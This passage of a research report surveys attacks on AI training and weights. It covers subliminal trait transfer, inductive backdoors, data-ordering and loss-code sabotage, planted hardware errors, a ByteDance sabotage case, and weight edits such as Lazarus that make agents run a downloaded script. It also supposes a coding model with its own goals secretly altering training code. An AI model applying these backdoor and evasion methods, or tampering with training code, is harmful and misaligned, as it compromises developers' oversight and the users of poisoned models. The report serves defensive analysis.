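$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $x$ is the task, $y$ an attempt, $R$ the grader's score, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ the probability that the model makes that attempt. High-scoring attempts become more likely. An attacker can alter the tasks or the grader, but the attempts come from the model. If the payload occurs in one attempt in a million and the run includes a few thousand attempts at poisoned tasks, the altered grader will probably never get the chance to score it. The attacker would have to plant the behaviour by other means first, or choose a payload that the model already produces now and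 then.

Insecure code is one such payload. A grader that only checks whether a program works gives working solutions the same score whether or not they are secure, and a small change to its tests could favour the insecure ones. Developers can make such mistakes by accident, so investigators might find it hard to tell a sabotaged grader from a carelessly written one. This argument is based on how the training works, and experiments would have to show how much an attacker could gain in practice.

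### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pass a trait to another model through data unrelated to the trait. They called this subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) summarises their design. The researchers give a teacher model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats, and ask it to do something unrelated, such as continuing a list of numbers. They fine-tune a student model on the teacher's answers, without the instruction, and then ask it about animals. The student names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

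In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. They kept only the teacher's answers that consisted entirely of three-digit numbers and separators, and trained the student on 10,000 of them. When the teacher had a preference for wolves and the student was tested with the model's default standing instructions, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% in the best setting. The share was only 13% to 20% when the standing instructions in the test differed from those in training.

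Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust. Like Cloud and colleagues in their experiments on open models, they used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights $W_0$ alone and learns a correction to them:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices, $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction, and the rank $r$ limits how complex that correction can be. The trait transferred best at medium ranks and not at all when they trained the full weights, so they call subliminal learning a fragile artefact of LoRA. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced it with full fine-tuning in a Pythia model with 160 million weights. LoRA is therefore not necessary, though it may make the effect easier to produce in other models.

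Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different random weights. Tang and colleagues tried many more combinations of models and settings. They trained control students on numbers from a teacher without the trait and counted the runs in which the real student gave the favoured animal a higher probability than any control student did.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
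|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, an open series with a different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

All these counts were far above chance, so a shared base is not required, but without one the gain is usually tiny. The medians leave out runs that failed to beat the controls, which makes the weaker combinations look better than they were. A few settings still worked surprisingly well. The largest gain between Pythia models with different starting weights and data order was 61 points.

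The mathematical explanation from Cloud and colleagues assumes that both models start from the same weights, $\theta_0$. Acquiring the trait moves the teacher by a small amount $\Delta_T$. Its output on an input $x$ then changes by about $J_x\Delta_T$, where the matrix $J_x$ describes how sensitive the output is to each weight. Suppose that the student takes one training step of size $\eta$ towards the teacher's outputs, with squared error as the loss. It moves by

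$$\Delta_S=\eta\sum_x J_x^{\top}J_x\,\Delta_T$$

and therefore

$$\Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T=\eta\sum_x\lVert J_x\Delta_T\rVert^2\;\ge 0$$

A sum of squares cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. If the teacher learned the trait through a gradient descent step on some loss, a small enough step by the student cannot raise that loss and will usually lower it. A student with different starting weights has different sensitivities $J'_x$, so its step contains $J_x'^{\top}J_x$ in place of $J_x^{\top}J_x$, and the product can be negative.

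The proof covers only one training step from the shared starting point, as *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out. Using a small model that reads handwritten digits, that paper offers evidence that the gradient alignment continues over many steps and helps pass on the trait. The proof also does not predict how strong the effect will be, or why some traits pass and others do not. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student learns a vector that shifts its internal activations much as the teacher's instruction shifted the teacher's.

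A preference for wolves is harmless, but *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which capabilities and backdoors passed from teacher to student in the same way. Developers often train a new model on the outputs of one of their earlier models. If the two share a base model, the conditions are close to those in which the effect is strongest.

Draganov and colleagues adapted the method to ordinary questions and answers, and used it to pass a liking for a country, a religion or a politician from one model to another, even when the models came from different companies. None of the data filters they tested reliably removed the poison. The share of poisoned examples mattered more than their number: 2,000 among 3,000 clean examples worked as well as 4,000 among 6,000. Souly and colleagues found that the number matters more for backdoors. The results probably differ because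 a preference without a trigger competes with every clean example, as general damage does in pretraining.

### Backdoors that appear nowhere in the data

An attacker can also rely on the model to infer a backdoor from its training data. Betley and colleagues, in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), fine-tuned models on narrow sets of facts and found that the models generalised far beyond those facts. A model trained on outdated 19th-century bird names answered questions on other subjects as though it lived in that century. The researchers trained another model on 90 biographical details that together match Adolf Hitler, such as a fondness for Wagner, but don't identify him individually. When a trigger from the training data was present, the model took on his persona, although the data contained no examples of the harmful behaviour.

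Researchers have created what they call an inductive backdoor, in which the training data contains neither the trigger nor the harmful behavior. They trained a model on the benevolent goals of the machine in the second *Terminator* film. When they told the model that it was the year of the first film, in which the corresponding character is a killer, it adopted the killer's goals. No training example had paired that year with those goals, so the model had evidently generalized from what it learned about the films in pretraining.

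This method gives the attacker fewer options than an ordinary backdoor, which can connect almost any phrase to almost any payload. The attacker needs a pattern that the model has already learned and that ends in the desired behaviour, and cannot be sure which of several possible generalisations the model will learn from the examples. But a reviewer who read every example would find nothing false or harmful in them.

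### Checking the data and recording who wrote it

Reading the training examples would catch some of these attacks. Someone who knows about security can recognise a security hole in a sample program, and most people can recognise a helpful answer to a harmful request. Post-training data is also small enough to read. At a minute per example, one person could read Alpaca's 52,000 examples in about 870 hours, or five months of full-time work. A spot check would be much less useful. If 25 of 5,000 examples are poisoned, a random sample of 100 misses all of them about 60% of the time.

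A list of numbers from a teacher that loves wolves is a different matter, because an ordinary model could have written the same list. The evidence is in the collection. Let $p_T$ be the probability of an answer under the suspect teacher and $p_0$ its probability under the same model without the trait. The average evidence in one answer is

$$D=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_T}\left[\log\frac{p_T(y)}{p_0(y)}\right]$$

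and $n$ independent answers contain $nD$. If $D$ is 0.001, a single answer is practically no evidence, but 10,000 of them add up to 10, typically a likelihood ratio of about 22,000 to one. Someone who has only the data cannot do this calculation, because it requires $p_0$.

Tang and colleagues found that part of the signal can be as simple as how often each number appears. They replaced the numbers in clean sequences with random draws that followed the biased teacher's number frequencies, which made their order meaningless. In Pythia models, these artificial sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect. An auditor with a clean set for comparison could probably have noticed the difference by counting how often each number appeared. But counting would miss many cases. In OLMo models, the sequences produced only 5% to 36% of the effect, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic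 Distillation* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which shuffling the numbers eliminated it.

In on-policy distillation, which developers increasingly use in post-training, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies only its probabilities for each next token. A reviewer who read the training text would therefore see only the student's own writing. Tang and colleagues also passed on preferences this way, after screening the text for the favoured animal and related words. A few hundred different passages, reused many times, gave about 90% of the effect of 20,000.

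Provenance records could supply the comparison that the auditor lacks. If the developer records which checkpoint wrote each batch and under what instructions, an auditor can have the same checkpoint write a clean batch and compare the two. A difference would show where to look, but it would not prove an attack, because honest changes to the instructions also alter the output. The records would also show whether teacher and student share a base model, and which later models to recheck if a teacher is found to be compromised. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep such auditable records, which would need protection such as tamper-proof logs. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance with checks on the whole data distribution and audits of the trained model.

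A record of a model's origin offers little protection if the original model was already poisoned. Semgrep cites computer scientist Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture about a compiler, a program that turns source code into software, that secretly inserted a backdoor into every later version of itself without any trace in the source code. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a reply on a personal blog, argues that the way to check a model for similar tampering is to retrain it from verified data, which outsiders can do only if the developer publishes both the data and the weights.

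Testing the teacher takes fewer resources, but two teachers with the same test result can affect their students differently. When Tang and colleagues moved statements of a preference from the end to the beginning of the teacher's training documents, the resulting teacher was about as biased but passed on much less of the bias. To judge the risk, an auditor would also need a record of the teacher's training data and, if another model wrote that data, a record of that model's training data too.

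## Interference with the training run itself

Someone who can change the training program, its settings or the machines it runs on can alter the model without changing the training data, so an audit of the data will not detect the tampering.

### One training step

Training repeats one short cycle many thousands of times. The software averages the model's losses on a batch of $B$ examples, calculates the gradient, which gives the direction in which that average rises fastest, and moves the weights a small distance the opposite way:

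$$\hat L_k(\theta)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{batch }k}L_i(\theta),\qquad \theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\eta\,\nabla\hat L_k(\theta_k)$$

The step size $\eta$ is a setting the developer chooses. Most training programs carry part of each step over into the next, so a bad step can affect later ones.

An attacker can interfere with any part of this formula. He can choose which examples go into batch $k$, change how the code calculates the loss, or change $\eta$. Faulty hardware can return a wrong gradient even when the code and the data are correct.

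The effect of a changed setting is easiest to see for a single weight whose loss is a parabola with curvature $h$. With step size $\eta$, each training step multiplies the weight's distance from its best value by $1-\eta h$. If $\eta h$ is 0.1, a hundred steps remove almost all of the error. If a saboteur cuts $\eta$ to a tenth, 37% of the error remains after the same hundred steps. If the saboteur raises $\eta$ until $\eta h$ exceeds 2, the error grows with every step and the run soon fails visibly. A saboteur who wants to stay hidden would therefore do better to make the step size somewhat too small. The run would look healthy, but the developer would get a weaker model than the computing power should have produced.

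### Clean data in a harmful order

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, ruined image classifiers by changing nothing but the order of the training data. (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the cycle described above.) To see why order matters at all, take a model with one weight and two batches, with losses $\tfrac12(\theta-p)^2$ and $\tfrac12(\theta-q)^2$. Training on the first batch and then the second leaves the weight $\eta^2(q-p)$ higher than the reverse order does. With a step size of 0.01, that is one ten-thousandth of the distance between $p$ and $q$. Over a whole pass through the data, the part of the movement that depends on order is approximately

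$$\eta^2\sum_{j}\sum_{k<j}\nabla^2\hat L_j\,\nabla\hat L_k$$

Random shuffling keeps each batch roughly typical of the dataset, so the small effects of data order do little harm. An attacker looks for an order in which these effects add up.

The researchers trained a small stand-in model on the same data as the real model, as that data came in, and used its loss to rank the examples. The attack therefore needed no access to the real model. They then either reordered whole batches or sorted individual examples into new batches, for instance from easy to hard. The ranges below cover four sorting rules.

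| Model | Normal accuracy | Whole batches rearranged | Examples sorted into new batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 10 kinds of image | 90.5% | 78.2–79.7% | 26.1–31.0% |
| ResNet-50, 100 kinds of image | 75.6% | 51.5–54.0% | 18.0–31.4% |
| Small classifier of news articles | 90.9% | 90.4–91.8% | 56.5–89.2% |

The last column overstates the attacked models' performance because its figures come from the first pass through the data, when the attacker was still collecting examples. After that pass, the image models did little better than guessing. Rearranging whole batches was a much weaker attack. It had no effect on the news classifier, and ResNet-18 lost at most 1.6 points when the researchers used freshly drawn batches in every pass.

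An attacker can also plant a backdoor using only clean images. Each training step updates the weights using the batch's gradient, so the attacker can look for ordinary examples whose combined gradient resembles that of a poisoned batch. In experiments with a trigger pattern spread over the whole image, the attack success rate averaged 91% when the attacker could see the model and used batches of 32 images. It fell to 69% with batches of 128. When the attacker had only a stand-in model, the rate ranged from 49% to 68%. A trigger that covered less of the image worked poorly whether or not the attacker could see the model.

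Language models train on much larger batches, which probably makes it harder to find a matching gradient, although Shumailov and colleagues argue that a larger dataset helps the attacker by providing more examples to choose from. Pretraining also tends to go through most of the data only once, so the attacker has no first pass in which to rank it, but an insider with a copy of the dataset could rank it beforehand. The insider could put the attack code in the operating system, the storage system or the sampling software, since all three handle the data on its way to the model. Shumailov and colleagues point out that developers rarely test whether the sampling is random.

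### Altered loss code

An attacker who can get a change accepted into the training code may need nothing else. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, assumed that he never sees the training data, the run or the finished model. Their malicious code sat in the part of the program that calculates the loss. During training it made altered copies of the examples, with the trigger added and the attacker's labels attached, and returned a blend of losses:

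$$\ell=\alpha_0\,\ell_{\text{main}}+\alpha_1\,\ell_{\text{backdoor}}+\alpha_2\,\ell_{\text{evasion}}$$

The rest of the program then minimized this blend as if it were the ordinary loss. An attacker cannot know the right proportions in advance, so the code calculated them during the run from the gradients of the separate losses. The optional third term trained the model to evade a particular backdoor detector.

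A ResNet-18 trained this way recognised 65.3% of ordinary test images, the same as without the attack, and gave the attacker's label to 99% of images with the trigger. The researchers also attacked a language model with 82 million weights while fine-tuning it to sort film reviews into positive and negative. Its accuracy stayed at 91%, but it classed 98% of reviews that mentioned a certain director as positive. Reviewers could set off this trigger unknowingly by naming the director, so nobody had to insert it.

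Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that the tests supplied with three popular open-source training libraries checked the dimensions of the loss but not its value, which left manual code review as the only real protection. The attack needs extra time and memory, though the attacker can reduce both by altering only a tenth of the batches or waiting until training is nearly finished. A user would notice the slowdown only if she knew how long the run should have taken. A frontier developer is better placed to notice it, because computing time is expensive enough for the developer to measure closely.

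All the models in these two papers were tiny by today's standards. The loss-code attack seems more likely than the data-order attack to work on large language models, because the altered code in effect poisons the data in memory, after any filter has checked it. Very little poison was enough in the experiment by Souly and colleagues, and poison produced by a function should have much the same effect as poison read from a file.

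### Why sabotage can pass for bad luck

Hardware failures often interrupt large training runs, which makes deliberate interruptions harder to detect. Suppose a run uses 16,000 chips and each chip fails on average once every five and a half years. Chip failures then interrupt the run about eight times a day. If a saboteur causes one more interruption every day, the excess after $D$ days is $D$, while the normal random variation is about $\sqrt{8D}$. The excess reaches twice that variation only after 32 days, assuming the failures are independent and the engineers know the normal rate exactly.

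In silent data corruption, a faulty chip returns a wrong result without an error message, so the run continues. Each chip in a large run calculates a gradient for part of the batch, and the software averages the results. With $M$ chips, an error $e$ in one chip's gradient shifts the average by $e/M$. A huge error can still ruin the step, but a small one can't be told apart from the ordinary differences between batches.

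Small errors matter more if they always point the same way. Over $T$ steps, random errors partly cancel, so their total grows roughly with $\sqrt T$, while the total from a constant error grows with $T$. After 10,000 steps, a constant error has pushed the weights about 100 times as far as random errors of the same size. An attacker who controlled a few chips would therefore want a constant error, but finding one would not prove intent, because a damaged circuit can also repeat the same mistake.

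Bugs in the training code are just as ambiguous, and training on graphics chips gives slightly different results from one run to the next, so engineers can't treat every discrepancy as suspicious. Exactly repeatable training would remove much of this uncertainty. Banerjee and Aarne don't cover bugs and inefficiencies planted to slow AI development in their report, but they consider such attacks "quite plausible", especially during an intense race between the United States and China.

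### What loss curves and checkpoints reveal

Developers plot the loss as a curve throughout a run. Each time they save a checkpoint, they also measure the validation loss, which is the loss on text kept out of training. Banerjee and Aarne argue that crude tampering with the weights would appear as a sudden rise above the expected curve. But if someone alters the code before the first step, the curve has no break. The developer can then only compare it with a forecast, usually one based on smaller runs. If those runs used the same code, the forecast reflects the same flaw.

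Training loss can improve under attack even as the model gets worse. When Shumailov and colleagues reordered whole batches, ResNet-18 reached a training loss of 0.02, compared with 0.13 in a normal run, but its loss on test images was 2.09 instead of 0.42. In a loss-code attack, the altered program also produces the reported loss figures. It is therefore safer to have a separate program measure the loss on held-out data.

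Even an accurate validation loss is only an average. If tampering raises the loss by $d$ on a fraction $f$ of the validation tokens, the curve rises by

$$\Delta\hat L=f\,d$$

If a backdoor raises the loss by 5 on one token in a million, the average loss rises by 0.000005, which nobody could see among the normal fluctuations. If the trigger never occurs in the validation text, the backdoor adds nothing to the validation loss. A smooth loss curve is therefore fair evidence against sudden, general damage but hardly any evidence against a backdoor.

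Checkpoints become more useful once someone has discovered a flaw and knows how to test for it. If the model kept the behaviour after it first appeared, an investigator can find the two checkpoints it appeared between by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about ten tests for 1,000 checkpoints. She can then search the code changes, settings and access logs from that interval.

### The ByteDance case

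The intern whom Reese and colleagues mention worked for ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. ByteDance dismissed him in August 2024 and published a statement in October, after rumours spread online. The company accused him of having "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project in its commercial technology team, according to the translation quoted in Futurism's *Intern Fired by TikTok Owner for Sabotaging Its AI Model*. It denied that he had affected commercial projects, online services or its large models, and said it had informed his university and an industry association.

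According to DIGIT, ByteDance said that rumours involving more than 8,000 graphics chips and losses of tens of millions of dollars were "seriously exaggerated". The company also said that the fired intern had never worked in its AI Lab. Rogelberg (2024) nevertheless presented $10 million in damages as fact in the headline of *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*.

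ByteDance then sued him in a Beijing court, seeking 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology (Wang and Jin, *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*). NDTV's *TikTok Maker Bytedance Sues Intern For AI Breach, Seeks 9 Crore* named him as Tian Keyu, a postgraduate student at Peking University. He allegedly manipulated code and made unauthorised modifications, according to a Chinese legal newspaper that NDTV cited and that had drawn on an internal ByteDance memo. NDTV also described the target as the company's infrastructure for training large language models, which appears to conflict with ByteDance's statement that its large models were not involved.

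The court found that Tian had breached his contract, ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan, far less than the claim, and deprived him of all his wages, according to IT之家's *挑战李飞飞*, a Chinese news report on an interview he gave to Bloomberg. In the interview, Tian admitted that he had acted wrongly, but he described shutting down another intern's program rather than altering code. He said that he did it to free computing power for other researchers, and that he was retaliating in kind. ByteDance did not respond to questions about the dismissal. The report does not give the date of the judgment or the court's reasoning, and a breach of contract would fit either side's account.

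Two other claims are unconfirmed and have even weaker support. Cybersecurity Help's *ByteDance fires intern for allegedly sabotaging internal AI model* repeats a Chinese news report that a ByteDance engineering team had trouble finding the source of the disruption. If true, this would be a rare real example of sabotage that engineers could not immediately tell from a fault. An anonymous commenter quoted by Futurism claimed that malicious code had ruined several months of research. Tian's admission supports the claim that someone else's work was deliberately interrupted, but covert tampering with training code remains an allegation.

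In a second Chinese case, the damage could not be mistaken for a weak model. In September 2024 an engineer at a Beijing company deleted 89 terabytes of files, including training material and models, which halted a department's training. Staff noticed after 17 hours. According to 星島頭條's *AI算法工程師做內鬼 17小時清空公司AI遊戲89TB數據* (2026), prosecutors concluded that he had wanted storage space to run an acquaintance's model on the company's machines, and a court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison. Tian said he also wanted computing resources. Nothing in these reports suggests that either man tried to make a model misbehave.

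### When AI systems write the training code

Until recently, an attacker who wanted to change the training code had to write the change himself, persuade an employee to do so or compromise an outside library. Now he could also act through a model that writes code for the laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne cite earlier statements from Microsoft and Google that AI generated 25% to 30% of their new code. They also cite Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code and reported that AI had written all the code he contributed in December 2025. Cherny's report covers only his own code, but the older percentages are probably much too low for a whole laboratory today.

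An attacker who poisons a coding model could make it alter training code whenever it recognises it, much as the models in AISLE's demonstration misbehaved only when they changed Linux kernel files. The company's staff would then approve and run the change. If the altered code trains the next coding model, the attacker might compromise that model too without breaking in again. A model with goals of its own could alter training code in the same way without any outside attacker.

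Code review gets harder as the number of changes grows. If engineers accept five times as many changes and spend the same total time on review, each change gets a fifth of the time. They could have a model review the code, but a copy of the model that wrote it may have the same flaw, so a model from another developer would be better.

An automatic test could run the loss code on a fixed batch and compare the loss and gradient with those from a short, independently written program. This checks much more than the shape of the loss, but an attacker can plan for it. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a model from scratch, their malicious code did nothing until the loss fell below a chosen threshold, so a test on a new model would have missed it. The developer would have to repeat the comparison on checkpoints from throughout the run, with batches that the code cannot recognise as a test.

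Coding agents can operate the training run as well as write its code. If an agent restarts failed jobs and adjusts settings overnight, the next morning the engineers may have only its account of what went wrong, so they need logs that the agent cannot edit.

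## Changes to saved weights

A model can be compromised even after an untampered training run on clean data, because its weights are stored in files that someone may be able to alter. An attacker with write access can replace a checkpoint, train it a little further on their own examples, or edit some of its weights directly.

### Replacing or retraining a checkpoint

Replacing a checkpoint takes the least technical skill, because the loading software accepts any file whose tables of numbers have the right names and dimensions. The difficulty is finding a substitute that performs about as well as the original. For a frontier model, the best source is the developer's own storage. A checkpoint from earlier in post-training has the right dimensions and most of the final model's abilities, but it may lack the training that taught the model to refuse harmful requests. The developer would notice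 if it repeated its safety tests on the copy it deploys, but not if it tested only the checkpoint it had chosen. Bringing in a substitute from outside would mean moving a lot of data, since a model with a trillion weights fills 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight.

When a model's weights are published, an attacker doesn't have to break in anywhere, because anyone can upload a doctored version to a public hub and wait for users to choose it. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) points out that people who run such models often download a compressed, fine-tuned or merged version from a hub instead of the original release.

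An attacker who retrains a saved checkpoint keeps the original model's abilities and pays only for a short training run. Paxton-Fear's run took an hour and cost less than $100. The attacker still needs suitable examples and enough graphics memory to train the model, but editing the weights directly reduces both requirements.

### From image classifiers to language models

In 2020, Dumford and Scheirer planted backdoors in image classifiers by editing their weights. Two years later, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin developed the idea into a systematic attack in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. Their attack uses the many neurons (small computing units) in a trained network that respond to arbitrary patterns and hardly affect the answer. In one type of classifier, they could tamper with about 90% of the individual pattern detectors and lose less than 5% accuracy. They strengthened a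 few of these neurons until they responded clearly to the trigger, and connected them to the label the attacker wanted.

Across four datasets and four network designs, the attack succeeded at least 96% of the time and lowered accuracy by about 3% at most. On a standard set of small photographs, it needed 50 sample images, while a poisoning attack needed at least 1,000 poisoned images to do as well. Editing the weights took a few minutes for small networks and about an hour for the largest. The researchers also kept each altered weight within the normal range for its layer, and it was hard to tell the edited networks from clean ones with a statistical check of the weights.

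Hong and colleagues concluded that no defence can catch every backdoor of this kind, though they believe that for any particular backdoored network, some test would expose it. They compare the defender to a customer who receives a compiled program and wants a tool that finds any hidden function in it. Such a tool can recognise known tricks, but not every new one.

Direct editing of language models grew out of attempts to correct facts. In 2022 Meng and colleagues located weights in a model's middle layers that help it recall a fact, and changed what it recalled with a rank-one update, the simplest form of the LoRA correction described earlier. Such an update can change all 16.8 million entries in a 4,096-by-4,096 table, but 8,192 numbers are enough to describe it.

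Mithril Security, a French company, used this method in 2023 for a demonstration called PoisonGPT. It edited GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion weights, to state a chosen falsehood, and uploaded the result to the model hub Hugging Face. According to Zeng and colleagues, the edited model performed normally on standard benchmarks. This is unsurprising, since even a benchmark with thousands of questions will rarely include one about the altered fact. PoisonGPT showed that an otherwise sound model could be distributed with a false fact in it, but the edit had no secret trigger, so any user who asked about that fact would get the false answer every time.

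BadEdit, by Li and colleagues in 2024, treated the backdoor as a piece of knowledge to edit into the model. Others extended the approach to triggers that are whole concepts and to free-text payloads, or used edits to stop a model from refusing harmful requests. Zeng and colleagues note that when a method spreads the link between trigger and text over several layers, the attacker has less control over the exact wording as the text gets longer. This matters little if the text is a hostile opinion, but a computer command usually fails if one character is wrong.

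### Lazarus: a command in a handful of neurons

An AI agent acts by writing commands in a fixed format, which other software extracts and runs. An attacker needs the agent to write only one short command, which can download a longer program from the attacker's server and run it with all the agent's permissions. Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft tested how small a change to the weights could produce such a command. Their method, Lazarus, alters fewer than ten neurons.

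A language model represents each position in a text as a long vector $h$, which it updates layer by layer. Part of each layer's update is a sum over thousands of neurons:

$$\text{update}(h)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}a_n(h)\,w_n$$

Here $a_n(h)$ is the strength of neuron $n$'s response and $w_n$ is the fixed direction in which it pushes the vector. In the last layer, a push directly changes which token the model is likely to write next. Lazarus takes a few neurons in that layer that have almost no effect on ordinary text and changes them to respond when the trigger is present. Each one pushes the model towards one token of the command, so a seven-token command takes about seven neurons.

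To find neurons that the model can spare, the researchers silenced groups of them and measured how far the model's predictions moved on a set of ordinary contexts $X$:

$$\kappa=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,p_{\text{silenced}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. By a standard inequality, the average share of probability that shifts between tokens is at most $\sqrt{\kappa/2}$. With 128 neurons silenced, $\kappa$ stayed below 0.001 in two of the models, so on average no more than about 2.2% of the probability shifted. Both models therefore had many more spare neurons than the attack needs. However, a neuron is only known to be idle on the contexts in $X$, and it may matter for other kinds of text.

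The table gives the results for triggers that appear while the agent is working, in a tool's output or in its own text.

| Model | Neurons edited | Recorded runs used to fit the edit | Attack success rate | Payload on clean test runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B (Nvidia) | 7 | 23 | 98.8% | None |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% | None |
| Qwen3.6-27B (Alibaba) | 6 | 23 | 51.0% | None |
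| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% | None |

The seven neurons in the 8-billion-weight model come from a layer of more than 12,000. When the trigger was in the user's request instead, the success rate was again at least 98.8% in 23 runs. The 27-billion-weight model was clearly harder to attack with few examples, but two models are too few to say whether size was the reason. The researchers also successfully edited Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT.

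Nemotron did not produce the payload in any of 2,169 clean test runs. This favors the attacker, but the actual rate of false triggers could still be as high as about 0.14%. At that rate, an agent that processes 1,000 similar contexts a day would accidentally run the command about once a day.

The success rates probably overstate how well the attack works. The researchers used recorded runs and checked whether the model predicted every token of the command when given the preceding tokens. In real use, an agent generates those tokens itself, often partly at random. If each token of a seven-token command had a 90% probability, the agent would write the whole command only 48% of the time. The triggers were common words that appeared in about half of the recorded agent runs. A simple classifier could distinguish those runs from the others better than chance even before the word appeared, so the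 edited neurons may respond partly to the kind of task rather than only to the word.

TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a demonstration in which Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, changed ten neurons in the Nemotron model and had it repair a server as an agent. The agent worked normally for three turns. When the server returned an error message, the agent issued a terminal command to download and run an outside script. The article doesn't give a success rate over repeated trials.

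An attacker also has to know or guess the format in which the victim's agent software expects commands. Zeng and colleagues made one edit to the Qwen model meant to work with several formats. The edited model predicted the complete command in 75% and 26% of triggered runs for two formats used in fitting the edit, and in 40% for a format not used in fitting. So the attack can carry over to unfamiliar software, but its success rate there is much lower than the headline figure.

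They say benchmarks don't reveal the backdoor. The clean Qwen model completed 41 of 88 terminal tasks, and two edited versions completed 37 each. Each model tried each task only once, so a gap of four could easily be chance. On mathematics problems, the edited versions' single-attempt success rates matched the original's or were up to four percentage points lower. These scores would give a developer little reason to suspect tampering.

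Only the basic version of Lazarus needs no training. The figures in the table come from a refined version, which trains the edited neurons for 500 ordinary steps and leaves the other weights unchanged. Direct editing and retraining therefore overlap, and the clearest difference between them is how many weights change. If each neuron has three vectors of 4,096 numbers, which is typical for a model of this size, seven neurons contain about 86,000 weights, or roughly 0.001% of the model's 8 billion.

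To use Lazarus, an attacker must be able to write to the weights before deployment, but doesn't need to control the victim's agent software or its instructions. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, the attacker could get that access through an insider's permissions or a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system. Microsoft had not observed anyone using the technique in an attack. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, the head of information security at the security company Exabeam, says that the "framing gets ahead of the evidence", though he agrees that companies should prepare. That seems fair, because the experiments show what someone with write access could do but don't measure how often attackers get it.

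Zeng and colleagues credit Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.5, with autonomously discovering the core idea in February 2026. The idea is that someone can edit idle neurons one by one and chain them into a command. Although they call the discovery autonomous, TechRadar reports that Papailiopoulos had asked the agent to investigate whether anyone could backdoor a model without retraining it. The agent found most of the answer through repeated experiments, and the researchers spent the following months formalising and testing it.

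### Edits that language models write themselves

With Lazarus, the attacker still needs a specialised procedure and recorded runs of the target. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (Wang, Lu and Li, 2026) tested whether a general language model could plant a backdoor given only the target's weights and a description of the wanted behaviour. The editing model could inspect and change the weights, but it had no task examples and could not run the target or calculate gradients. The researchers gave the editing model no feedback and tested the result only after it had finished.

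They used five editors and three small targets: a model that reads handwritten digits, an image classifier (ResNet-18), and a 500-million-weight language model that they had fine-tuned to sort news articles into four subjects. The table gives the attack success rate, followed by the accuracy on ordinary inputs in brackets.

| Editor | Digit reader | Image classifier | News sorter |
|---|---|---|---|
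| None (before editing) | 0.6% (95.0%) | 1.3% (92.0%) | 0.9% (94.8%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% (95.0%) | 100% (90.5%) | 100% (94.5%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% (95.0%) | 100% (83.5%) | 0.9% (94.5%) |
| Kimi-V3 | 100% (95.0%) | 100% (85.8%) | 0.9% (80.7%) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% (95.0%) | 100% (69.5%) | 3.5% (75.5%) |
| Tencent Hy4 | 100% (95.0%) | 1.3% (91.6%) | 1.0% (94.8%) |

Only GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, backdoored all three targets. In the digit reader, it changed six weights, while the other editors changed between 913 and 8,475. Of the successful edits to the image classifier, the one by DeepSeek's model changed the fewest weights, 29,769 compared with Astra's 83,407, but did the most damage. Its false trigger rate was 24%, so even a cursory test would have exposed it.

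Wang and colleagues could not determine how likely an editor is to succeed when asked for a backdoor. They had no complete record of attempts, so they could not report refusal rates or how many attempts failed before the editor returned a usable model. The payload was also easy, since the language model only had to choose one of four labels when the article ended with a certain word. This is much easier than making an agent run a command. Sol wrote an explanation of how the trigger might travel through the network, but the researchers could not confirm that any edit worked that way.

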